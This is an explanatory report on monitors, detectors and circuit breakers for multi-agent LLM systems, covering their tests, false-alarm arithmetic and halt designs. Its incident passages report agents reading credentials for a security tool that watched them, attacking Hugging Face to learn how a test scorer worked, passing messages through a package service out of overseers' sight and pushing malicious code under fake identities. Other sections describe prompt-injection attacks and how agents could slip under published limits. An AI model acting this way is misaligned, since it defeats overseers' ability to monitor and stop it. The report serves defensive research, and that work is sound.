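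A score like this can't detect a mistake that every agent makes. If all forty clinics' agents could read one another's messages and wrote the same message choosing the same supplier, each would score −1, the most normal score possible. The clinic's glove orders might also go undetected, because "Order 100 boxes" and "order 459 boxes" are almost the same sentence and their vectors would probably be close.

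Other detectors use a graph neural network, which repeatedly mixes each agent's vector with those of the agents that write to it. After two rounds, the vector also reflects what those agents received from others. A final step turns the vector into a probability that the agent is compromised. A detector can also combine all the agents' vectors into one and score the whole group.

### Attacks the detector has seen, and attacks it hasn't

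A supervised detector learns from examples labelled as normal or harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made their own examples in *G-Safeguard*. They had groups of agents answer quiz questions together and told some agents to spread wrong answers. In other runs, they planted harmful instructions in tools or false statements in agents' memories. After each round of conversation, G-Safeguard flags suspicious agents and blocks their outgoing messages.

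Wang and colleagues trained one version of their detector, G-Safeguard, on groups of eight agents and tested it on groups of up to 80. With 65 agents, the share giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds was 51 per cent without the detector and 12 per cent with it. But in tool attacks on groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the detector than without it in all four network layouts. That could be chance variation between runs, or the detector may have cut off healthy agents that were helping.

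BlindGuard is unsupervised, which means it learns without labelled attacks. Miao and colleagues gave it only normal conversations, then created artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some of the vectors. The network learned to place normal agents close together and the noisy ones further away.

Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen compromised agent higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

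| Test | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets of planted attacks, with G-Safeguard trained on labelled attacks | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| False memories, with G-Safeguard trained only on altered prompts | 0.60 to 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.79 |

G-Safeguard was nearly perfect at detecting the kinds of attack it was trained on, but only slightly better than guessing at detecting false memories, which were missing from its training. This is the best evidence for training detectors on normal runs. Although the attack was new to the detector, the experimenters had planted the false memories themselves and had compromised exactly three agents in every test.

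BlindGuard relied on knowing the number of attackers, because it always flagged the three highest-scoring agents. If it found only two of the attackers, it also flagged one innocent agent. In a healthy group, it would have cut off three innocent agents. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. The threshold worked about as well in some layouts and noticeably worse in others, but they did not report how often it flagged healthy agents.

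An outside test was less favourable. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) tried both detectors on agents that recommend products and found that, in most settings, BlindGuard "moderately reduces" the spread of bad information among the agents representing users.

### A language model as the judge

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes tools as well as agents in the graph and uses language models to judge each message and action. The monitor also keeps a library of attack paths, which are routes through the graph that a known type of attack would take.

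In one case study, a malicious email made an email assistant send false information. The attack went from the inbox to a sorting agent, then to a replying agent and the outgoing mail. A legitimate automatic reply takes the same route, so the monitor had to judge the messages by their content.

He and colleagues considered treating every unexpected route as a possible attack, which would have suited unanticipated failures, but rejected this because it would produce too many false alarms. Instead, a language model proposes suspicious routes and security experts review them. This makes the monitor more practical, but it relies more on someone having anticipated the failure.

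| | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | SentinelAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it learn from? | Labelled attacks | Normal runs plus artificial noise | System descriptions and expert review |
| How large were the groups? | Up to 80 agents | Up to 50 agents | 3 and 4 agents |
| What were the failures? | Planted, mostly of kinds seen in training | Planted, not seen in training | Planted, on routes in its library |
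| How many did it detect? | Over 80% accuracy in role-playing groups | AUC of 0.60 to 0.94 | The attacks in two case studies |
| How often did it raise false alarms? | No rate in the main results | No rate | No rate in the main results |

None of these results shows that a detector can find a failure nobody anticipated. They also lack false-alarm rates, so they don't show whether it would be practical to let a detector halt the system automatically.

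### Detectors from 2026

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to stop harmful messages before they reach their recipients. It simulates how a message would change each agent and the whole group, then compares the result with patterns learned from normal runs. A large mismatch suggests that the message is harmful. SAIGuard then blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it, so the agent can keep working.

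The threshold also comes from normal runs:

threshold = median error + *k* × 1.4826 × typical distance from the median

The typical distance is itself a median, so a few strange runs have little effect on it. The operator chooses *k*. If normal errors are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median is 10 and the typical distance is 1. With *k* set to 3, the threshold is about 14.4.

SAIGuard raises an alarm if the error for the group or for any single agent exceeds its threshold. This makes false alarms more likely in larger groups. If each agent's error had a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold on a harmless message, independently of the others, there would be false alarms on about 6 per cent of such messages in a group of six agents and about 39 per cent in a group of fifty.

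In a pilot with six agents, Shi and colleagues planted a tool attack and measured how far the agents' states moved from normal. No agent's state changed by more than 3 per cent, but the group's state changed by 52 per cent. This supports measuring the group, though the size of the gap depends on how they combined the agents' states, because a plain average of six similar vectors couldn't move by much more than 3 per cent. They report that SAIGuard reduces the success of attacks and outperforms detectors that act afterwards, but these tests also used planted attacks.

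*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it runs, instead of a graph. It compares them with their average in normal runs. This could reveal a compromised agent whose messages look ordinary. But customers of commercial models can't usually see activations, and a detector that checks each agent separately could miss a failure spread across several normal-looking agents.

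### Errors that nobody planted

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on mistakes that agents made by themselves. The methods included G-Safeguard and BlindGuard but not the two newer systems. Groups of specialised agents worked through simulated escape rooms, where they had to choose puzzles, ignore false clues, do calculations and use tools. The software that generated each room also generated the correct answer to every step, so nobody had to label the mistakes by hand.

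Nearly a fifth of the agents' actions were wrong. Ma and colleagues published summary scores instead of detection and false-alarm rates, but readers can estimate those rates from the scores.

| Detector | AUC | Wrong actions caught | Correct actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 59% | 9% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.83 | 50% | 7% |
| BlindGuard | 0.42 | 13% | 19% |
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 18% | 18% |

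XGBoost, a general-purpose learning program that does not use the graph, performed best. It used the length and duration of the agents' replies and a vector representing everything written so far. G-Safeguard performed almost as well, but this test gives little reason to think that a graph is necessary.

BlindGuard did worse than guessing. The test may have suited it badly, since Miao and colleagues designed BlindGuard to find a compromised agent among healthy ones, and here any agent could make an honest mistake. But even the best method without labelled mistakes, another graph detector called DOMINANT, reached an AUC of only 0.70.

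These mistakes were more natural than planted attacks, but they were still anticipated, because XGBoost and G-Safeguard had learned from labelled mistakes of the same kinds. Ma and colleagues also divided the data by action, apparently without keeping whole runs together, so a detector may have trained on one part of a conversation and been tested on another. Every mistake was a wrong answer to a question with a known right answer, so the test didn't cover cases where a group fails even though every agent answers its own question correctly.

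### What a test of unanticipated failure would need

A convincing test would need two separate teams. The first would build the detector and fix its thresholds. The second would then run groups of agents on long, ordinary jobs and wait for failures to occur. It would judge harm from results outside the messages, such as unpaid invoices or empty cupboards, and keep only the failures that each agent's own checks had missed. The first team would not be allowed to adjust the detector after seeing those failures.

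The test would also need many harmless runs. If a detector raised no false alarms in 30,000 of them, one could be about 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 1 in 10,000. A test with a few hundred runs can't distinguish that rate from one ten times higher. Some of the harmless runs should include new models and new agents, because a working system will have those too.

Waiting for failures could take a long time. A faster test would replay a past incident to a detector built only from earlier records. The message board in the Hugging Face incident would be a good candidate, provided the designers used nothing recorded after the first message in May 2026 and didn't choose their measurements with the incident in mind. The second condition is hard to enforce now that the incident is public.

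### Why most alarms would be false

As with the price screens for collusion, most of a detector's alarms will be false if harm is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of harmful episodes and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones. That would be much better than anything in Ma and colleagues' test. If one episode in 10,000 is harmful, a million episodes would give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
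|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about 1 per cent. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *h* the share of episodes that are harmful, the share of alarms that are right is:

*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one harmless episode in 10,500. Catching every harmful episode instead of 95 per cent would barely help.

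Benchmark results can mislead for the same reason. About 59 per cent of XGBoost's alarms were right in the escape rooms, where nearly a fifth of actions were wrong. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only one episode in 10,000 was harmful, about one alarm in 1,500 would be right.

A company with 100,000 episodes a day would get about a thousand alarms a day from the better, hypothetical detector. It couldn't stop the whole system for each alarm, but it could do something minor, such as holding one message for a few seconds while a second check runs. If the second check had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, 90 of the 95 correct alarms would remain, along with about 100 false ones, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be right. Two detectors that read the same messages would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check should use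 other evidence, such as bank records or the contents of a file.

### Which agent, and which step?

Halting only part of a multi-agent system requires knowing which part to halt. Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure, usually the earliest step whose error caused the group to fail.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of records from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 records, 58 of them from a single hand-built system. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the records. The best original methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

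Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step because each agent usually takes several steps. In a run of 50 steps shared equally among five agents, a random guess would find the right agent 20 per cent of the time and the right step 2 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for naming the right agent.

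Newer benchmarks have changed what counts as a correct answer, so higher scores don't necessarily mean better diagnosis. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes a score that accepts a guess within a set distance of the right step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions the software-generated labels in some larger collections. Its own collection has only 289 cases, but experts labelled them, and the scoring allows for more than one reasonable explanation of a failure.

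All these benchmarks start from a run that has already failed, but a circuit breaker has to detect a problem while the agents are still working. Ma and colleagues provide some recent evidence on this from puzzles in which the same group of agents made several mistakes. They measured how often each method caught the first, middle and last mistakes.

| Method | First mistake | Middle mistakes | Last mistake |
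|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| XGBoost | 38% | 65% | 67% |
| DOMINANT | 53% | 40% | 2% |
| Average of all 25 | 29% | 47% | 29% |

G-Safeguard and XGBoost mostly detected mistakes after they had begun to accumulate. Halting only the agent that set off the alarm would often stop an agent that had received bad information and leave the source running. DOMINANT was better at finding first mistakes but still missed almost half of them.

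An operator who doesn't trust the diagnosis has to stop more agents. Suppose five agents pass work along a line and the fourth sets off an alarm. The fault could have started with any of the first four. Stopping all four would be safe but would stop almost the whole system. If the operator could be sure that the fault started with the second agent, they could stop only that one, hold the work it had already passed on and let the others finish unrelated jobs.

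He and colleagues have a separate category for failures that come from a chain of interactions, with no single agent at fault. In the shop with two copies of a price list, neither agent made a mistake, so it would be wrong to identify either one as the cause. Stopping either the clinic's forecaster or its ordering sub-agent would end the growth in glove orders, but the right place to halt would be the link that passes last week's order back to the forecaster. G-Safeguard can block an agent's outgoing messages and SAIGuard can block a single message, so both have a suitable way to halt such failures, but choosing the right link is still difficult.

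### When normal behaviour changes

Even a detector with a good baseline can become unreliable when the operator makes a legitimate change. In Ma and colleagues' escape rooms, agents running on GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,700 tokens (pieces of words) per run, while agents running on DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 10,900. If a company switched from the first model to the second, a detector that used message length would register a sixfold increase although nothing had gone wrong.

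A new model can also make different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was better than the older GPT-4.1 at arithmetic and reasoning but slightly worse at choosing which puzzle to do next. DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong puzzle but missed the real clue more than half the time. A detector trained on one model's mistakes might therefore miss different ones after an upgrade.

How much this matters depends on the detector. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations from GPT-4o-mini, and it recognised attackers about as well or better in groups running on some other models. In Ma and colleagues' test, supervised detectors also gave steadier results across models than language models used as judges. But those detectors were trained on data from the same models they were tested on, so the test doesn't show how they would perform on a new one.

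Changes to prompts and membership can have similar effects. In Ma and colleagues' graphs, each agent's vector includes its instructions, so rewording them changes the vector even if the agent behaves as before. BlindGuard uses the average of the whole group. When an agent joins a group of *N*, that average moves 1/(*N* + 1) of the way towards the newcomer, which is a fifth of the way in a group of four and about a fiftieth in a group of fifty. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats unusual patterns of agents joining and leaving as a possible threat. An operator who starts extra agents on a busy day might produce the same pattern.

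One answer is to retrain the detector after every change, but this takes time and requires new examples of normal behaviour. *From Few-Shot to Zero-Shot* (2026) proposes training one detector on many kinds of graph so it can work on new ones with few or no examples, though it covers graphs in general. Another answer is to let the baseline adjust continuously, but this risks treating a slowly growing failure as normal, as with the clinic's orders and OpenAI's package service.

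Keeping the baseline fixed between recorded changes would probably be safer. Before an upgrade, the operator could run the old and new versions on the same jobs, check the results and build a new baseline from the runs that went well. During the switch, alarms could go to a person instead of triggering a halt, although this would reduce protection when the system's behaviour was least familiar.

If the upgrade causes a failure, a baseline built afterwards will include that failure. The clinic could guard against this by keeping at least one measure that doesn't depend on how its agents write, such as the number of boxes of gloves in the cupboard.

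## Two designs for automatic halts: AgentCity and Google DeepMind

Whatever raises an alarm, the system needs a rule for when that alarm stops the agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives such a rule in exact numbers, and the paper's figures imply that it would often stop healthy agents. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described a more flexible scheme in which halts become stricter in steps, but they give no numbers for it. Neither team has published results from a test of its halts.

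### AgentCity's freeze and emergency stop

AgentCity is a design for a market in which agents with different owners work together on a large job, called a mission. The agents vote on how to divide the mission into tasks and then bid for them. The rules are in smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read and that run exactly as written. Ruan and Zhang work for the NetX Foundation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes an earlier version of the design, built around NetX's blockchain and token, so the foundation stands to gain if people adopt the design.

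A part of the contract called the Guardian freezes a task in any of three cases:

- The agent's output deviates from its baseline by more than 2σ, or two standard deviations.
- The agent makes more than 40 tool calls.
- The task generates more than 120 messages, which may mean that agents are stuck in a loop.

The task then stays frozen until someone on a human review panel releases it or declares it failed. If the Guardian freezes the same agent several times within 20 minutes, it declares an emergency stop for the whole mission and notifies the panel. The number of freezes required depends on the agent's reputation, a score from 0 to 1,000 for its past work. It takes three freezes for an agent with a low score, four for a new agent, which starts at 500, and six for an agent with a perfect score. The panel can remove a freeze from the count by marking it as a false alarm, but releasing the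 task does not remove it.

Blockchains are slow, so a second program running alongside the agent freezes it immediately, and the official record can lag by up to about six seconds. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a malicious program in the same environment could disable this local freeze. OpenAI's agents got into a similar position in July 2026 by reading credentials for the sensors of a security tool that was monitoring them.

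None of the thresholds has been tested. Ruan and Zhang write that their experiments are in progress and that all their claims are hypotheses. They ran a pilot with five agents only to check that the experiment was feasible. The Guardian's pseudocode also seems to contain a mistake. After an emergency stop, it is supposed to double the 20-minute window for the agent responsible, so that a repeat would be easier to catch. But the stored length of the window starts at zero, so doubling it has no effect unless another part of the program stores the 20 minutes first. The pseudocode has a function for releasing a frozen task but none for ending an emergency stop.

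### What the deviation score measures

Like the detectors that read agents' messages, the Guardian turns text into vectors. It uses two embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Voyage AI, and measures how far the agent's output lies from a baseline. A threshold given in σ normally applies to a standard score:

z = (d − μ) / σ

Here *d* is the distance between the current output and the baseline, μ is the average distance in normal work, and σ is the standard deviation of those distances. If the average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05, an output at a distance of 0.34 scores 2.8. In Ruan and Zhang's example of an eight-step task, a score of 1.4 at the third step passes, while a score of 2.8 at the sixth would freeze the task.

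Ruan and Zhang put the false-alarm rate at 2.28 per cent, which is the chance that a normally distributed score lands more than two standard deviations above its average. That figure is for one score, and the Guardian has two. If their errors were independent, requiring both scores to exceed 2σ would lower the rate to 0.05 per cent, while requiring only one would raise it to 4.5 per cent. Ruan and Zhang mention an agreement requirement, but the pseudocode takes a single number and doesn't show how the two scores produce it. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because both models score the same output and would probably flag many of the same things.

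### How often healthy agents would freeze

If each step has a 2.28 per cent chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance that a healthy agent is frozen at least once in *n* steps is 1 − 0.9772ⁿ. Over 50 steps, that is 68 per cent.

A hundred healthy agents that each take five steps in 20 minutes would cause about 11 freezes, or one every 105 seconds. The Guardian counts freezes separately for each agent and triggers an emergency stop when one agent reaches three. The chance of this happening in those 20 minutes would be about 1 per cent, even if every agent had a low reputation and the panel released each task immediately. If the Guardian instead stopped at three freezes across the whole mission, it would almost always stop.

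Five steps in 20 minutes is slow for a program, though. If each agent took 50 steps and an emergency stop required four freezes, the chance of a stop would rise to about 93 per cent. The panel would probably fall behind before then, because it would have to review a freeze about every ten seconds. Agents waiting for review can't be frozen again on the same task, so there might be no emergency stop. The mission would instead stall one task at a time, and every task that depended on a frozen one would also have to wait.

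These rates are hard to reconcile with Ruan and Zhang's forecast that governance will delay fewer than 3 per cent of rounds by the end of their main experiment. The experiment has 250 tasks in 200 rounds. If each task takes eight steps, an average round has ten steps, and about a fifth of rounds would include a false freeze. For the forecast to hold, the false-alarm rate would have to be much lower than 2.28 per cent, or most freezes would have to cause no delay.

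Real scores are unlikely to be normal and independent. Whatever the shape of the distribution, up to a fifth of scores can lie more than two standard deviations above the average. An agent that starts an unfamiliar but legitimate kind of work may also score highly on every step. False alarms would then be concentrated on a few agents, and repeated freezes of one agent trigger an emergency stop.

### What a higher threshold costs

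AgentCity lets people set the threshold anywhere from 1σ to 5σ. A higher setting causes fewer false freezes but misses more harm. The size of that increase depends on how unusual harmful output looks, which nobody has measured for AgentCity. The table assumes that harmful steps score 3σ on average, with the same spread as normal ones.

| Threshold | False freezes per step | Chance of a false freeze in 50 steps | Harmful steps missed |
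|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 15.9% | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 68% | 16% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 7% | 50% |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.2% | 84% |

Moving from 2σ to 3σ cuts false freezes by a factor of 17 but triples the share of harmful steps missed. That may be a good trade for a failure that continues over several steps. If an agent took five harmful steps and their scores were independent, a 3σ threshold would miss all five only 3 per cent of the time. But it would miss a single harmful payment or deletion half the time, so a lower threshold for irreversible actions would make more sense than a single threshold for all actions. Even then, as with the message detectors, most alarms would be false if harm were rare.

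### Slow drift

If an agent's baseline comes from its own recent output, the agent can change a great deal without getting a high score. Suppose the baseline is the average of the previous 20 outputs, and each output moves 0.02σ further in the same direction. The average lags 10.5 steps behind the current output, so the gap stays at 10.5 × 0.02σ = 0.21σ however long the drift continues. In general, a drift of δ per step against the average of the previous *n* outputs produces a constant gap of δ(*n* + 1)/2.

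This raises the chance of a freeze from 2.3 to 3.7 per cent per step, and a busy review panel would struggle to tell the extra freezes from ordinary false alarms. The frozen output resembles what the agent wrote an hour earlier, so releasing the task seems reasonable each time. After 500 steps, the agent's output is 10σ from where it started. With a baseline fixed at the start, the average output would have crossed the threshold after 100 steps.

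AgentCity is unclear about which kind of baseline it would use. One passage describes deviation from the agent's behavioural baseline, and another describes deviation from its mandate, the job it was given. A mandate doesn't drift, so comparing output with it could catch slow changes. But this comparison would also raise more alarms when an agent legitimately had to do something its mandate didn't describe.

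### Groups that look normal one agent at a time

The deviation score and the emergency stop each apply to one agent at a time. If forty clinics' agents each placed one ordinary order with the same supplier, every score would be low and no agent would come near 40 tool calls. The Guardian has no measure of the agents' combined activity.

When agents vote in AgentCity, each one ranks all the proposals, and the system checks for pairs of agents whose rankings are suspiciously alike. One of its measures is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of proposals that two agents put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1. With five proposals there are ten pairs, so two agents that disagree about only one pair score (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

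The planned test plants a group of five agents that submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang admit is the easiest case to detect. Checking for identical rankings would still cause false alarms when there are few proposals, because five proposals can be ranked in only 120 ways. If 100 agents ranked them at random, about 41 of the 4,950 pairs would match. Agents built on the same model would probably match more often, even without colluding.

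### Caps on calls and messages

Plain limits on tool calls and messages need no baseline, and some agents get stuck in loops. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often agents called the same tool with the same arguments at least three times in a row. One model did this in 28.9 per cent of its samples.

A cap of 40 calls lets a stuck agent repeat itself 40 times, and it also stops a healthy agent that needs more than 40 different calls. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a narrower breaker for long scientific jobs. The breaker counts consecutive turns in which the agent's response is identical to the last one and nothing lasting has changed. It warns at three such turns and stops the run at six. It also counts turns without visible progress but never stops a run for that reason, because an agent may spend many turns reading or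 waiting for a long calculation.

The higher cap can miss real faults too. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) injected faults into missions that a main agent shared with four helpers. In one configuration, agents sent 28 calls to a service that had stopped working, with 3 to 14 calls in each affected mission before a watchdog program closed it. AgentCity's cap would not have tripped in any of these missions, though an ordinary software circuit breaker could have.

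The message cap might also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged just over 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each, which is less than half of AgentCity's limit for one task.

Lower caps can also stop agents from doing useful work. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of agents that behave harmfully after running into errors, found that the harmful runs were longer on average than the others, which suggests stopping runs that go on too long. In the paper's preliminary trial of this idea, a step limit prevented meltdowns but made the agents much less useful. A limit cuts off some runs in which an agent is recovering from an error by legitimate means.

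### DeepMind's graded halts

A system can tolerate more false alarms if its halts start gently. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a series of responses for large markets of agents. They worry that general intelligence could first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single system. Under their proposal, agents would trade inside a controlled market with monitored gateways to the outside world.

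The proposed triggers include volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a burst of newly created tools. The mildest responses raise the cost of each transaction or limit how fast particular agents or parts of the market can act. The strongest response pauses all non-essential activity. Related controls cover sudden gains in ability. For example, if one agent starts creating many others, the market could quarantine it and cap its resources. In an emergency, operators could disable dangerous tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

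Higher fees mainly affect agents that act very often. Suppose a call normally costs a tenth of a cent and the market raises the price to ten cents. An agent that makes 20 calls an hour would pay $2 an hour instead of 2 cents, while one stuck in a loop of 10,000 calls an hour would pay $1,000 instead of $10. With a $50 budget, the looping agent would run out of money in three minutes instead of five hours. Without a budget, the higher fee would not stop it until its owner saw the bill.

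| Question | AgentCity | DeepMind's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Each agent's output and tool calls, and messages on each task | Transactions, volatility, concentration of resources, new tools and abilities |
| What threshold trips it? | 2σ, 40 calls or 120 messages; three to six freezes of one agent in 20 minutes for the whole mission | Not specified |
| Who or what acts? | The Guardian; the review panel can also freeze tasks | Automatic rules; authorised overseers can also stop agents |
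| What does the halt cover? | One task, then the mission | Anything from one agent to all non-essential activity |
| How fast does it act? | At once | Not specified |
| How does activity resume? | The panel releases each task; the Guardian's code has no step that ends an emergency stop | Full operation resumes once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it |

The proposal also has no rule for moving from one step to the next and no definition of non-essential activity. Operators would need to agree on what counts as non-essential before an emergency, because every owner will consider their own agents essential. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development, and intend the framework for future networks much larger than today's.

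Their rule for resuming requires every anomaly to be classified before the market returns to full operation, so a failure that nobody understood could keep the market restricted for a long time. Stock exchanges avoid this weakness. In 2010, for example, E-mini trading resumed months before regulators could explain the crash. The rule's wording leaves room for limited operation in the meantime, which may be the most important part of the plan when a new kind of failure occurs.

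Tomašev and colleagues address one problem that AgentCity's freeze does not solve. They want the market to track all the work an agent has passed to others, so that an overseer who stops the agent can stop that work too. With such a record, the clinic that shut down its purchasing agent on Friday would not have received more gloves on Monday.

### Watching for groups with new abilities

DeepMind's plan includes a monitor that would map which agents interact and look for small groups that are becoming tightly connected, a pattern no single agent's log would show. It would look especially for groups that are also gaining resources or solving problems they recently could not solve.

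Density, a common measure of connection, is the share of possible links that exist. Six agents have 15 possible pairs, so if 14 of them exchange messages, the group's density is 0.93. In a market of 1,000 agents with 5,000 linked pairs, overall density is about 0.01, so the group of six would be easy to find.

Deciding whether the group is dangerous is harder. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that takes four agents. One gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them in code, and a coordinator writes the summary. This is ordinary teamwork, but it would match two of the warning signs, because no single agent could produce the report and the four would exchange messages constantly. The monitor would therefore have to consider how wide a range of problems a group can solve and how quickly that range is growing. Tomašev and colleagues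 suggest following trends as well as thresholds, because there may be no clear moment when a group becomes dangerous.

The map also has to include the right links. OpenAI's agents communicated by leaving files in a package service, so a map of direct messages between them would have been empty. Agents can also delete themselves, copy themselves or act through others, which would break up the record of a group that had stayed together.

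### Secret or published triggers

In AgentCity, anyone can read the thresholds, including the agents. Tomašev and colleagues instead recommend triggers that change and that participants can't see, as in a financial audit. They expect capable agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, for instance by spreading out a burst of transactions. An agent that knew AgentCity's limits could stay under them by combining several commands into one tool call, or by sending fewer but longer messages.

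Publishing the limits helps honest users. AgentCity lets the owner of an agent that will need 60 tool calls ask in advance for a higher cap, up to 200. If the cap were secret, the owner would learn of it only when the agent stopped with the work half done. Publishing also lets outsiders check the rule, and they could not have worked out AgentCity's false-alarm rate or noticed the window that never doubles if Ruan and Zhang had kept the details secret. Apart from gaming, the main drawback of publishing is a possible magnet effect, like that seen in some stock markets.

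A secret cap may not stay secret for long if it never changes. If the Guardian freezes an agent on its 41st call, that agent has learnt the cap and can tell others if they have a way to communicate. Secrecy can also give agents a reason to attack the monitor, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Publishing a safe level and randomising the cap above it would keep most of the benefits of both published and secret limits. A market could promise never to freeze a task during its first 30 tool calls, then draw the cap for each task at random between 31 and 50. An agent that wanted to be certain to avoid a freeze would have to stay within 30 calls, and other agents would learn very little from one freeze. Owners would still know what a halt covers and how to end it. The independent overseers in DeepMind's plan could inspect the parts that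 remained secret.

### Simulations of halts

The published simulations mostly test what happens after a system has identified the faulty agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) maps the dependencies among 17 agents. When one agent fails, the rules block the six that depend on it, two directly and four indirectly, and the other ten keep running. This is a useful way to decide how much to halt, provided the map is complete.

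*Airlock* (2026) simulates containment on a much larger scale, using a real control program and computer-generated workflows. In 24,266 runs, no contaminated action of a protected type went through after the program confirmed containment. The result doesn't cover harm done before that confirmation.

The same study compared a selective cut, which isolates only part of a workflow, with a full quarantine. In 1,860 runs where the fault spread, the selective cut raised the share of clean outcomes by 0.91 percentage points but preserved 0.76 points less work, even though it isolates less of the workflow. Both differences are small, so the choice hardly mattered in these workflows. When the fault spread, the Exit guard setting did worse than the selective cut, by 5.3 points on clean outcomes and 6.2 points on work preserved. Nearly all of that gap disappeared when Airlock also revoked outgoing access.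 The simulator determined how the fault spread in these runs, so they don't show how language models would pass it on.

*Four conditions* used a real language model, though it tested halts less than recovery from faults. Its researchers placed the same 17 faults in 40 missions under each of three configurations. The main agent's session survived all 40 missions in two configurations and 37 in the third, which had to rerun whole missions after some faults. One of the first two rebuilt only the failed step.

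None of these studies shows how quickly a halt would have to act in a real group of agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which treats faults as infections, lists the missing data, all of which must come from the same system: how often faults arise naturally, how many agents each fault reaches, how many of those agents adopt it, and how long recovery or containment takes. Its experiments covered 20 scenarios and a single handoff from one agent to another.

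The calculation would be simple if the data existed. Suppose a faulty agent passes work to four others an hour and one in ten of them adopts the fault. Each faulty agent then creates 0.4 new ones an hour. If it runs for five hours before being halted, it will have created two, and the fault will spread faster than the halts can remove it. For the outbreak to shrink, each faulty agent would have to be halted in less than two and a half hours.

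## Who can stop agents that belong to many organisations

An organisation that owns every agent in a group can halt them all. When the agents belong to several organisations, each owner can stop only its own, and perhaps none can see what the whole group is doing. Reid and colleagues therefore sort multi-agent systems by how much common authority the agents are under, because that determines which controls exist and who can use them.

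### Three levels of common authority

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules. In an open environment, agents meet through public infrastructure such as email and the web, and no central authority governs them. The forty clinics whose agents all chose the same glove supplier could be in any of these three situations.

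| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the clinics buy gloves? | One health service owns all forty agents | Forty independent clinics buy through one marketplace | Forty independent clinics order by email and on suppliers' websites |
| Who can see that one supplier is getting most of the orders? | The health service | The marketplace | Nobody for certain; the supplier sees only its own orders |
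| Who can halt the orders? | The health service | The marketplace, if its rules allow it; each clinic for its own agent | Each clinic for its own agent; the supplier, by refusing orders |

Owning all the agents can make a quick halt possible but doesn't guarantee one, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. After detecting unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. One of the agents had tried to add malicious code to a public software project, using fake identities to win approval. The project's maintainer had refused the code, but only the institute could stop the agent from trying another project.

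Some companies can stop agents belonging to many owners, because those agents depend on them. A company that runs a language model can cut off every agent that uses it, which is a powerful but very crude way to halt them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts what happened when the American government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July.

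Agents could also be halted through the chips they run on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation could stop agents in an open environment, but only if governments coordinated to put the mechanism in all the most advanced chips.

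### One stop order through a chain of agents

Suppose the manager of one clinic orders its purchasing agent to stop. The agent has already told its ordering sub-agent to buy 300 boxes of gloves. The sub-agent has placed the order with a supplier's sales agent, which has asked a courier's agent to book a van. The clinic's bank has received an instruction to pay. To stop all this, the manager has to get through several steps:

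1. The purchasing agent stops. It delegates nothing more, but the work it has already delegated continues.
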